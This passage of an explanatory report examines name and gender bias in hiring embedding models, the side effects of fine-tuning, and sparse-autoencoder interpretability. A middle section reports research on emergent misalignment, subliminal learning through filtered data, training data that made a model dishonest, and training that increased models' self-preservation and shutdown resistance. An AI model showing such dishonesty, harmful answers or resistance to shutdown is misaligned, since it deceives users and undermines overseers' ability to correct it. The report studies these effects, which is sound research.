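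They then kept the names the same and made changes that should not matter to an employer. In one test they replaced ten characters with those on neighbouring keys, to imitate typing errors. In another they replaced each line break with a space. Both changes usually had less effect than a new name. One exception was mistral-embed, where replacing the line breaks pushed out 73% of the top five, more than changing the name did.

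Much of the movement in the rankings therefore comes from general instability, which would remain even if a designer removed every association with race. But instability alone cannot explain why mistral-embed excluded more than twice as many résumés when the name was changed to a woman's as when it was changed to a man's. Names seem to have an erratic individual effect and a smaller group effect that differs from model to model.

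The instability can also affect groups unequally. If people from one country tend to format their résumés in a way that a model handles badly, they will rank lower even if nothing else about their nationality affects the score. To predict this, a designer would have to know how each group formats its résumés and how the model reacts to formatting.

### Eleven models in five languages

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at Malt, a French company that matches freelancers with clients. It tested 11 embedding models that anyone can download, including small versions of model families widely used in late 2026. A language model wrote 4,019 freelancer profiles and 200 project descriptions, based on patterns in 660,000 real profiles. It also wrote 669 "twins", which differed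 from an original profile only in gendered words, such as pronouns and the masculine or feminine form of a job title.

In English and Dutch, switching the gender moved a profile by less than half a place on average, whichever model the researchers used. The top ten did not change. In French, Spanish and German, where many more words have masculine and feminine forms, the average shift ranged from 80 to 525 places.

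The table gives the direction of the shifts for six of the models, with the average number of places shifted in brackets. A direction of −1 means every shift favoured the masculine version, 1 means every shift favoured the feminine version, and 0 means they balanced. Larger shifts count for more.

| Model | Weights | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | 278 million | −0.99 (525) | −0.98 (471) | −0.97 (442) |
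| E5 large | 560 million | −0.96 (431) | −0.90 (341) | −0.87 (296) |
| Arctic Embed large | 335 million | 0.03 (109) | 0.40 (102) | 0.03 (113) |
| Arctic Embed 2 large | 568 million | −0.04 (114) | 0.12 (121) | −0.10 (113) |
| BGE-m3 | 568 million | −0.36 (152) | −0.29 (163) | −0.53 (176) |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 596 million | −0.22 (106) | −0.21 (80) | −0.46 (123) |

A model's size does not predict how far it leans towards masculine or feminine profiles. BGE-m3 and Arctic Embed 2 have the same number of weights, but BGE-m3 leans further towards masculine profiles in all three languages. A model with a small overall lean can still be sensitive to gender. Arctic Embed 2 moved French profiles by 114 places on average, but about equally in both directions, so individual freelancers could gain or lose many places.

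Most of the large shifts happened far down the list, where few clients would look, but the top of the list changed too. With the smallest E5 model in French and German, no freelancer stayed in the top ten after the gender changed.

General benchmarks did not even reliably predict which model would find the best freelancers. Arctic Embed 2 scored 58 on a standard multilingual benchmark, below Qwen3's 65, but ranked profiles for the project descriptions more accurately than any other model in the study.

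The near-zero result for English does not show that these models are unbiased. The English twins differed by only a few pronouns, and the study did not vary names. Only one person checked the twins, and most of the work was in technology. Jouanneau and colleagues warn against treating a good result as evidence that a model is fair.

### Models that answer in words

Audits of language models that give written answers show how quickly a prediction can go out of date, although they do not measure embeddings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people.

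GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black applicants. Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. A developer who used tests of the 2023 model to predict the direction of bias in later models would have been wrong about most of them. Gao and colleagues think changes in the later stages of training caused the shift, but they did not test this.

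The direction of the bias can also depend on what the employer asks for. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models were up to three times as likely to hire women as otherwise identical men, yet recommended lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of that gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When the descriptions were the same, a man's name and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models.

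Employers can change the result unintentionally through the wording of their job postings, which a model's developer cannot know in advance. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that postings with assertive wording lowered the scores that six models gave to female candidates, while wording about cooperation partly reversed this. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered language in job descriptions may explain why studies disagree about which sex the models favour.

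### What a designer can foresee

Designers know before testing that the model processes names and that a very small effect can move someone across a cutoff. Some disparity is therefore likely, but designers can't tell from these facts which group it will disadvantage.

Designers who know about past discrimination can reasonably guess which way an embedding will lean. Of the 33 results Jouanneau and colleagues report for French, Spanish and German, 26 lean towards the masculine version, as the traditional pattern would suggest, though some only barely. The guess is much less useful for a particular model, because none of size, base model or benchmark score has reliably identified the exceptions.

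The size of the effect is even harder to predict, because it depends on the applicants, whom the maker of a general-purpose model never sees. Suppose a résumé would rank fifth with a score of 0.730, but the applicant's name lowers the score to 0.727. The résumé stays in fifth place if the next one scores 0.715, but falls to twenty-fifth if the next twenty all score between 0.728 and 0.729.

Seshadri and colleagues found some evidence that names matter more when résumés are similar. Changing the sex that a name indicated excluded an average of 32% of top résumés among those written by a language model and 25% among those from the public collection. They think the effect was larger for the model-written résumés because these were mostly about technology and more alike. An employer that receives hundreds of similar applications for one job should therefore expect names to matter more than they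 did in a test on a varied pool. It can measure the effect on its own applicants, but would have to do so again after changing the model or training it further.

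## Can designers predict what further training will change?

Designers can predict some side effects of further training. The best method so far is to run the same training on another model and measure the result, which is much more reliable than reading the training data. With embeddings, it can be unclear even after training whether bias increased, because the answer can depend on how bias is measured.

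### Two ways of fine-tuning one model

In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Ekta Yadav of the recruitment company Randstad audited six embedding models of the kind used to match people with jobs. The cleanest comparison is between E5 base, a general multilingual model, and two fine-tuned versions of it. One version learned to separate relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones (binary classification). The other learned to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model (knowledge distillation).

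The audit used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. Within each profession, Yadav averaged the cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies. A lower average counts as more gender bias because the model places men's and women's biographies further apart. Across professions, the average was 0.776 for the original model, 0.764 after binary classification and 0.599 after distillation. The drop of 0.012 after binary classification could easily be chance. After distillation, the similarity fell in all 28 professions, so chance cannot explain the drop of 0.177.

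Yadav then repeated the comparison after re-centring the vectors (subtracting their average from each one) and after removing the directions along which they varied most. The effect of distillation was no longer stable and in some cases reversed.

Re-centring can reverse a result, as in this invented example. Suppose the first coordinate holds something all biographies share, the second reflects profession and the third reflects gender. The biographies average (3, 0, 0) before training and (1, 0, 0) afterwards, so re-centring sets the first coordinate to zero.

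| | Man | Woman | Cosine | Cosine after re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, 1, 0.5) | (3, 1, −0.5) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| After training | (1, 1, 0.4) | (1, 1, −0.4) | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Training has moved the vectors for the man and the woman slightly closer together, but it has also shrunk the coordinate that made everyone's vectors look similar. Measured bias therefore rises with the ordinary cosine and falls with the re-centred one.

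Distillation could plausibly have had this kind of effect. In one version, which Yadav gives as an example, the student copies only the gap between the teacher's scores for a relevant and an irrelevant document. If the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.8, a student that gives them 0.7 and 0.6 has copied the gap perfectly, so this training could lower every cosine by 0.2 without penalty. Yadav's measure would register that drop as bias, because it does not compare the similarity between men and women with the similarity among men or among women.

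Yadav therefore also relies on a second test, which checks whether a sentence is more similar to a stereotyped completion than to one that contradicts the stereotype. A general fall in cosines matters less here, because the test subtracts one cosine from another. For sentences about professions, the difference was 0.0018 for the original model, −0.0002 after binary classification and 0.0129 after distillation. Only the distillation figure differed significantly from zero.

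The other categories provide less evidence that distillation increases bias. For gender, the difference was 0.0132 after distillation and 0.0142 after binary classification, but only the distillation figure was statistically significant. For race, the original model had a significant difference of 0.0094, which distillation reduced to almost nothing. The second test is evidence that distillation strengthened stereotypes about professions, but not that it increased bias in general.

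The two kinds of training changed the same model in different ways. But a designer has to choose a measure of bias before predicting that bias will rise, and whether the prediction comes true can depend on that choice. Yadav did not test rankings, so an employer could not tell from the audit which applicants would move up or down.

### Two surprises in language models

Fine-tuning changes a language model's activations and an embedding model's vectors in much the same way, by altering the weights that compute them. Two surprising discoveries have led several teams to try to predict how fine-tuning will change a language model.

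In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data also gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports some broad misalignment even after training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum, although the lowest-voted answers caused more.

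Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning the same year. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes it, researchers tell a model that it loves cats, ask it to produce sequences of numbers, and discard any output that refers to cats. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the numbers, and the copy can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that an ordinary check of the data would miss the signal. Work cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the effect is fragile. Developers often train embedding models on other models' outputs, which might pass on associations in a similar way, but these experiments did not test that.

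Emergent misalignment, like bias in embeddings, is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cutoff. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in the length of the training responses explained much of why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

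### Reading the training data

Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4.7 model partly on data about business skills, and discovered after release that this data had made the model more dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), who cite this case in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built thousands of small datasets with similarly unexpected effects. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

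The team asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read samples from such datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each dataset would produce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Guessing would have done that well because many datasets produced several of the behaviours.

A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time. That figure overstates its ability, because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which happened to be true of two-thirds of the datasets. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour each dataset was meant to produce, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People would probably do better with ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues had searched for data whose effects are hard to foresee.

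### Adding the data's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning without changing any weights. They ran the original model on every training example and recorded its activations at the last piece of text, at each layer. They averaged these to get one vector per layer, $h$. Then they asked the model test questions and added a multiple of that vector to its activations $a$ as it answered:

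$$\tilde a=a+\alpha h$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data's average activation influences the answer. If two examples have activations (0.3, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.4), their average is (0.1, 0.3). With $\alpha = 2$, adding the scaled average changes an activation of (1, 0.2) to (1.2, 0.8). This is meant to push the model in roughly the direction that training would.

The researchers tested the method on data from models that had been told to love pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City, after filtering out anything that seemed related to these subjects. The table shows how often the 14-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 named each one as its favourite:

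| Subject | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the changes for pandas and the United Kingdom well. For Reagan, it got the direction right but missed almost all of the increase. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference nearly vanished. Training on ordinary data without the New York bias also cut that preference, to 0.8%, so the bias in the data probably did little to cause the fall.

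The way the researchers chose $\alpha$ makes even the good results hard to interpret. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. According to their appendix, they wanted the largest value that brought out the hidden preference while keeping the model's text coherent. That rule favours predictions of an increase, which may be why the method failed on New York. The predictions also depend heavily on $\alpha$. In one test on Reagan, the predicted rate fell from 17.6% at $\alpha$ = 2 to zero at $\alpha$ = 3, where the output was nonsense.

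Still, the method detected something that a keyword search and the language model GPT-4o both missed in the filtered data, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and what to look for. The method is more useful for warning that data may have a hidden effect than for estimating the size of that effect.

Other evidence suggests that a model's activations before fine-tuning help predict its behavior afterward. Zhang and colleagues used them to predict how harmful a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the whole phenomenon is predictable from the original model's representations. But the two measures it tested could not predict how misalignment would change when someone reworded the prompts.

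### Trying the same training on another model

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of predicting the side effects of further training. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and willingness to take risks. They fine-tuned three language models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, then measured how much the other 23 traits had changed, which they call spillover.

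The table shows how well each method predicted the order of the changes, from largest decrease to largest increase. A correlation of 1 means the predicted order was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to the untrained model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on the other traits | 0.58 |
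| Forecasts by the language model Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Training on data chosen to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |

Even the best method leaves about half the variation in the rankings unexplained. The instruction, given in a system prompt (standing directions the model receives before a conversation), is an alternative that takes little compute because it involves no training.

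The average effect of training on other traits predicted the changes equally well. Much of the spillover therefore does not depend on what the developer is trying to teach. In one model, a small Qwen, these shared changes moved it back towards its state before its maker trained it as an assistant, and it refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for users. A developer can therefore expect almost any fine-tuning to undo some of a model's earlier training.

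Some changes went against common sense. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests and more inclined to favour punishment, the opposite of what correlations in people would predict. Training models to claim they are sentient made them much more concerned with self-preservation. Each training run happened only once, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

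The method of training also mattered. When Hunter and colleagues rewarded the models for showing a trait, the side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on examples to imitate. Yadav likewise found that two kinds of fine-tuning changed one embedding model in different ways. A trial on another model is most informative when it uses the same training method as well as the same data.

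Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, looked for a way to avoid trial runs. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how often each model then acted on the others when values conflicted.

They also computed a vector for each value from a model that had not yet had this training. They averaged the model's activations over answers that supported the value and subtracted the average over answers that opposed it. Karvonen and Marks found their race direction in a similar way. If two values' vectors had a high cosine similarity, training on one value tended to strengthen the other. The correlation between similarity and this spillover was 0.45.

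When the researchers instead used a standard embedding model to compare written descriptions of the values, the correlation was only 0.05. Embedding examples of behaviour worked much better than embedding the descriptions, though not as well as using the activations. So a developer who expects two values to change together because their descriptions sound alike will often be wrong.

No method based on cosines could have predicted spillover perfectly, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, while training on one value may strengthen another without the reverse being true. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for such methods at 0.89.

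### What a careful developer can find out

None of these language-model studies tested hiring or fine-tuned an embedding model, but they suggest how a developer could investigate before fine-tuning a recruitment model and roughly what each check would require.

On a single graphics processor, Wang and colleagues took 28 to 42 minutes to fine-tune the Qwen model and about 8 minutes to predict the result with their method. For a job that small, a developer might as well do the training and test the result. Prediction saves much more time when training takes days or weeks. But their method, like Karvonen and Marks's edit, requires access to the model's internals.

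A developer can also try the data on a smaller model first. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82% also had the intended effect on a model about eight times larger. When tested on five other models, 72% of the datasets worked on all five. That figure fell to 53% for datasets whose effects none of three language models had predicted, so small trials are least dependable for the side effects that are hardest to foresee from the data.

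An employer could fine-tune one copy of an embedding model on its hiring records and another on neutral text, with the same settings. It could then rank the same résumés with the original and both copies, changing only the names. Differences between the original and the neutral copy would show how almost any training changes the rankings, and any further differences in the other copy would come from the hiring records. The employer should train each copy more than once, since Ye and colleagues found that some side effects did not reappear when they repeated the training.

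Designing the tests may take more work than running them. Hunter and colleagues needed 3,683 test questions to measure 24 traits, and they could detect changes only in those traits. An employer that tests only names associated with sex and race could likewise miss a change that affects older or disabled applicants. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when the new data looks harmless.

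## How far can an embedding be made readable?

Researchers can turn an embedding into a short list of described features that accounts for most of its content, though some of the descriptions are vague or wrong. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features. In tests on web search, people who read the descriptions could usually predict which of two documents a model would rank higher. No one has yet shown that a reader could use such a list to foresee a gap between groups of job applicants.

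### From a vector to named features

Features overlap in an embedding because there are more of them than coordinates. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more outputs than the embedding has coordinates, but activates only a few for any one text. Its encoder turns the embedding $x$ into a list of activations $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

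Training sets the two tables of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the offsets $b$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector $\hat x$ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Some designs have no fixed limit and add a penalty on the sum of the activations instead:

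$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less exact copy.

In this invented example, a résumé has the embedding (0.85, 0.45, 0.25, 0.05). The autoencoder has six features, $k$ is 3 and the offsets are zero. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each activation starts as the dot product of the embedding and the feature's direction.

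| Feature | Direction | Dot product | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Managing staff | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Charity work | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Woman's first name | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Welding | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Midwifery | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0 |

The résumé becomes 0.8 accounting, 0.5 managing staff and 0.3 charity work. The decoder turns these into (0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.00). This loses the first name, even though the squared error is only 0.01, about 1% of the original's squared length.

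The features also split up the résumé's similarity score. If $a$ is the advertisement's vector and $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, then

$$a\cdot x=a\cdot b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i z_i\,(a\cdot w_i)+a\cdot(x-\hat x)$$

The sum resembles the table of points at St George's. For a given advertisement, each feature has a point value, $a\cdot w_i$, which an employer could look up before any résumés arrive. The last term is the part of the score that the features do not explain. Suppose the advertisement's vector has a dot product of −0.1 with the direction for a woman's first name. The name then lowers the real score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the list of active features does not show this.

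If the advertisement vector has length 1, an unexplained remainder of this size could change the score by up to 0.1, though usually by much less. That maximum is more than twice the average gap Wilson and Caliskan found between résumés from the right occupation and the wrong one. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a vector closely and still miss something that affects a ranking.

### How features get their descriptions

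Training does not name the directions, or features, it produces in an embedding, so researchers collect texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did this for embeddings of medical articles. For each feature, they gave a language model the five passages and five search queries that activated it most, and two passages that did not activate it. The model labeled one feature "bone" because its texts were about bone tissue, regeneration and cells.

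A feature's description is a hypothesis, so researchers test it on new texts. Bouchacourt and Brison gave a language model only the description and asked how likely each text was to activate the feature. The correlation between its answers and the feature's actual activation was 0.44 for texts from the collection they had used to train the autoencoder, and between 0.23 and 0.33 for five other collections. Five medical experts did much better, with averaged answers that were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features the experts were tested on came from the 60 with the best descriptions, out of 3,072.

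### Predicting and explaining search results

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained autoencoders on SimLM, an embedding model for web search, using about 8.8 million passages. They varied the number of active features:

| | 32 active features | 128 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, compared with always guessing the average vector | 19% | 11% |
| Search quality kept when using the rebuilt vectors | 80% | 90% |
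| Odd passage correctly identified | 86% | 76% |

The last row comes from a test of how coherent the features are. A language model had to pick the odd one out from nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that did not. With more active features, the copy was more faithful but each feature was harder to interpret.

Park and colleagues then asked people to predict SimLM's rankings. Each person saw a query, two passages and the descriptions of the active features, and chose the passage they thought the model had ranked higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the kind of pair. In one version, the model had put an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and left out the relevant one. People were right on 92% of these pairs, although anyone who chose the relevant passage would have been wrong. This is good evidence that the descriptions conveyed something about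 the model itself. But the passages differed in content, so the task was easier than predicting the order of two résumés that differ only in a name.

Some features have descriptions too general to explain much. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search about Karl Marx's account of profit. An ordinary autoencoder linked the query to a passage through features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". To get more specific features, the researchers trained small networks to estimate, from a document's embedding, the embeddings of its summary, its purpose and a set of questions it answers. They then looked for features active in both the query and at least one of these estimated embeddings. For the same passage, this method found the feature "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

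That feature was inactive in the passage's own embedding, so it might have had nothing to do with the model's score. Cai and colleagues checked such cases by removing the shared features' directions from the original embeddings. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell further than when they removed the same number of features found by an ordinary autoencoder. Keeping only the shared features' directions raised the similarity. These results show that the chosen features, as a set, affect the score. Their autoencoder also rebuilt vectors more accurately than the ordinary one at every setting they tried, and a language model predicted which texts activate each feature better from its descriptions than from the ordinary one's. But they did not test whether people could use the descriptions to predict a ranking.

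Bouchacourt and Brison ranked documents directly by their features, which avoided the gap between the explanation and the model. One query asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd, while a passage about acne patients that didn't mention children ranked 4th. The acne passage scored higher on the features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance. The correct passage scored higher only on the feature for infant health, and it never used the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". Someone had to find the mistake before the features could be used to explain it.

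Ranking by 64 active features improved search on the collection used for training but made it worse on the other five. An employer that replaced its embeddings with readable ones could similarly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of résumé.

### Finding patterns in text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a new embedding of documents in which nearly every coordinate has a description. They ran the documents through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each autoencoder feature in each document. The method does not reconstruct existing embeddings, so it cannot explain why an employer's current model preferred one résumé to another.

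It can, however, find associations that nobody thought to look for. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language appeared with features for race, gender and religion. In the data used to train the language model Tülu 3, features for mathematics and lists in the questions appeared with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

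Jiang and colleagues then tested Tülu 3 and found that it had learned this pattern. It also used the phrase in answers to some programming questions with several parts and a named character. Reading features in the training data thus led to a correct prediction about the model, which is what a developer worried about discrimination would want. But this is a single case about a harmless phrase, and a fixed phrase is much easier to recognize than a small shift in rankings.

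The autoencoder, made by the company Goodfire, had 65,536 features, but descriptions were available for only 61,521. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. Someone looking for prejudice might need those features.

### How a list of features can mislead

If a table of points has no entry for sex, it does not use sex directly, but an embedding may still carry information about sex when the feature for it is inactive. A specialized feature can take over part of a broader one's role, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for girls' schools might carry the information that an applicant is a woman, leaving the general feature for women inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against treating an inactive feature as proof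 that the information is absent.

Park and colleagues found that features active in a large share of texts tend to be abstract and hard to interpret, so they gave such features less weight in the lists they showed to people. Their formula gives a feature active in half of all documents about a tenth of the weight of a feature active in one in a thousand. A feature for women's names might well be active in half of all résumés, so this weighting could push it far down the list.

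Researchers have suspected that very frequent features are an accident of how the autoencoder is trained. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B, where some features are active on 10% to 50% of word pieces. They removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any frequent features, so the original ones evidently reflect something in the model.

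Some of these features track position in a sentence or part of speech. Others seem to change meaning from text to text. One appeared to stand for facts about a casino in one passage and for healthcare in another. When Sun and colleagues boosted features like this, the model's writing moved towards the topic each had tracked in that passage. A single fixed description of such a feature would be misleading.

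Descriptions can also fit more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed the largest public set of labels written by human experts and found that 82.1% of the features shared a description with others. The usual test misses this because it checks only whether a description predicts one feature's activations. Two features could share the label "women in sport" and have opposite effects on a résumé's score.

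Two auditors can get different lists of features from the same model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random numbers. An auditor can train several autoencoders and look for features that recur, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence does not prove that a feature's description is right.

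### Do autoencoders find real features?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active in each vector, and some features were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. Bouchacourt and Brison used this better type, as did Cai and colleagues, but Park and colleagues used one of the other three. The results suggest that an autoencoder trained on résumés could easily miss features for uncommon names or small religious groups.

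The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting direction. The descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The two kinds also worked about equally well for editing facts in the model's output, scoring 0.73 and 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

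This comparison makes training look less useful than it is. The constrained directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A vector can meet that condition and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting one, so these features could still learn a good deal. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6 in another. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

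Other evidence is somewhat more favourable. In tests by Cai and colleagues, an untrained autoencoder's descriptions scored lower than those of their trained one. Bouchacourt and Brison found their features easier to describe than the original embedding's coordinates on all six collections.

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues explain much of the disagreement by separating questions that studies often conflate. A description may predict when a feature is active even though the model does not use that feature. A feature may also help change a model's behaviour without revealing how the model normally works. They recommend starting with a simpler tool, such as a probe, when researchers already know the target. In one comparison of ways to control the language a model writes in, a direction computed from differences between averages scored 84.5, and the version that used an autoencoder scored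 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

An employer worried about sex or race already knows what to look for, so a probe or a name audit is probably a better first step. The autoencoder's advantage is that it can reveal characteristics nobody had thought to test for.

### Models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should not rely on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person affected cannot tell which. Rudin wants designers to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or tables of points. She also argues that these are often as accurate as opaque models,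 or nearly so, when the data consists of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions.

Text is a harder case. In Park and colleagues' main test, the keyword method BM25, whose scores anyone can trace to particular words, scored 0.183 on a measure of how high the right passage ranked, while the embedding model SimLM scored 0.411. For 988 of 6,980 queries, BM25 did not find the right passage in its first 1,000 results, often because the query and the passage used different words for the same thing. A hiring tool that relied on keywords could miss a bookkeeper when the advertisement asks for an accountant. Ranking by the autoencoder's features scored 0.368, which recovers most of the difference between BM25 and SimLM.

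Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison for software that detects AI-written text. They used only features whose descriptions predicted activations well, with a correlation above 0.7, and gave each feature a weight. The table shows each classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Classifier | Texts like the training data | First new collection | Second new collection |
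|---|---|---|---|
| More than 930 measures of grammar, punctuation and word use | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Opaque neural network | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Described features | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

The described features, which came from a general language model, did slightly worse than the opaque network on familiar texts and better on new ones. When Dugan and colleagues took features from the opaque detector itself, the AUC on the first new collection was only 0.824, so making a model readable did not correct its weaknesses. On the much narrower task of detecting AI-written peer reviews, even the grammar measures were almost perfect. The accuracy lost by making a model readable therefore depends heavily on the task, and an employer would have to measure it for hiring.

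Rudin's argument still applies to a classifier built on described features. A person can read the weights in its last step, but an autoencoder and a language model with about 2 billion weights determine which features are active. If the feature "leadership experience" is more active for men's résumés than for women's with the same content, the table of weights in the last step will still look neutral. A table of points based on years of experience and required qualifications avoids this problem if people enter the facts themselves. It can still contain proxies, and it leaves out anything in the résumé that has no entry.

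### Could a reader have foreseen a disparity?

An employer could try to predict a disparity from an embedding's features. For an accounting job, it would compute the dot products between the features for men's and women's names and the advertisement's vector, then write down the expected gap before ranking anyone. A name audit would show whether the prediction was right. None of the studies of embeddings and autoencoders discussed here did this.

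The prediction could fail even if each feature's effect on the score were known exactly. A name may change how active other features are, because the model processes the whole text together. To find out, the employer would have to embed the same résumé with two names and compare the lists of features, but it could then find any gap by comparing the two scores directly. The features might still explain the gap.

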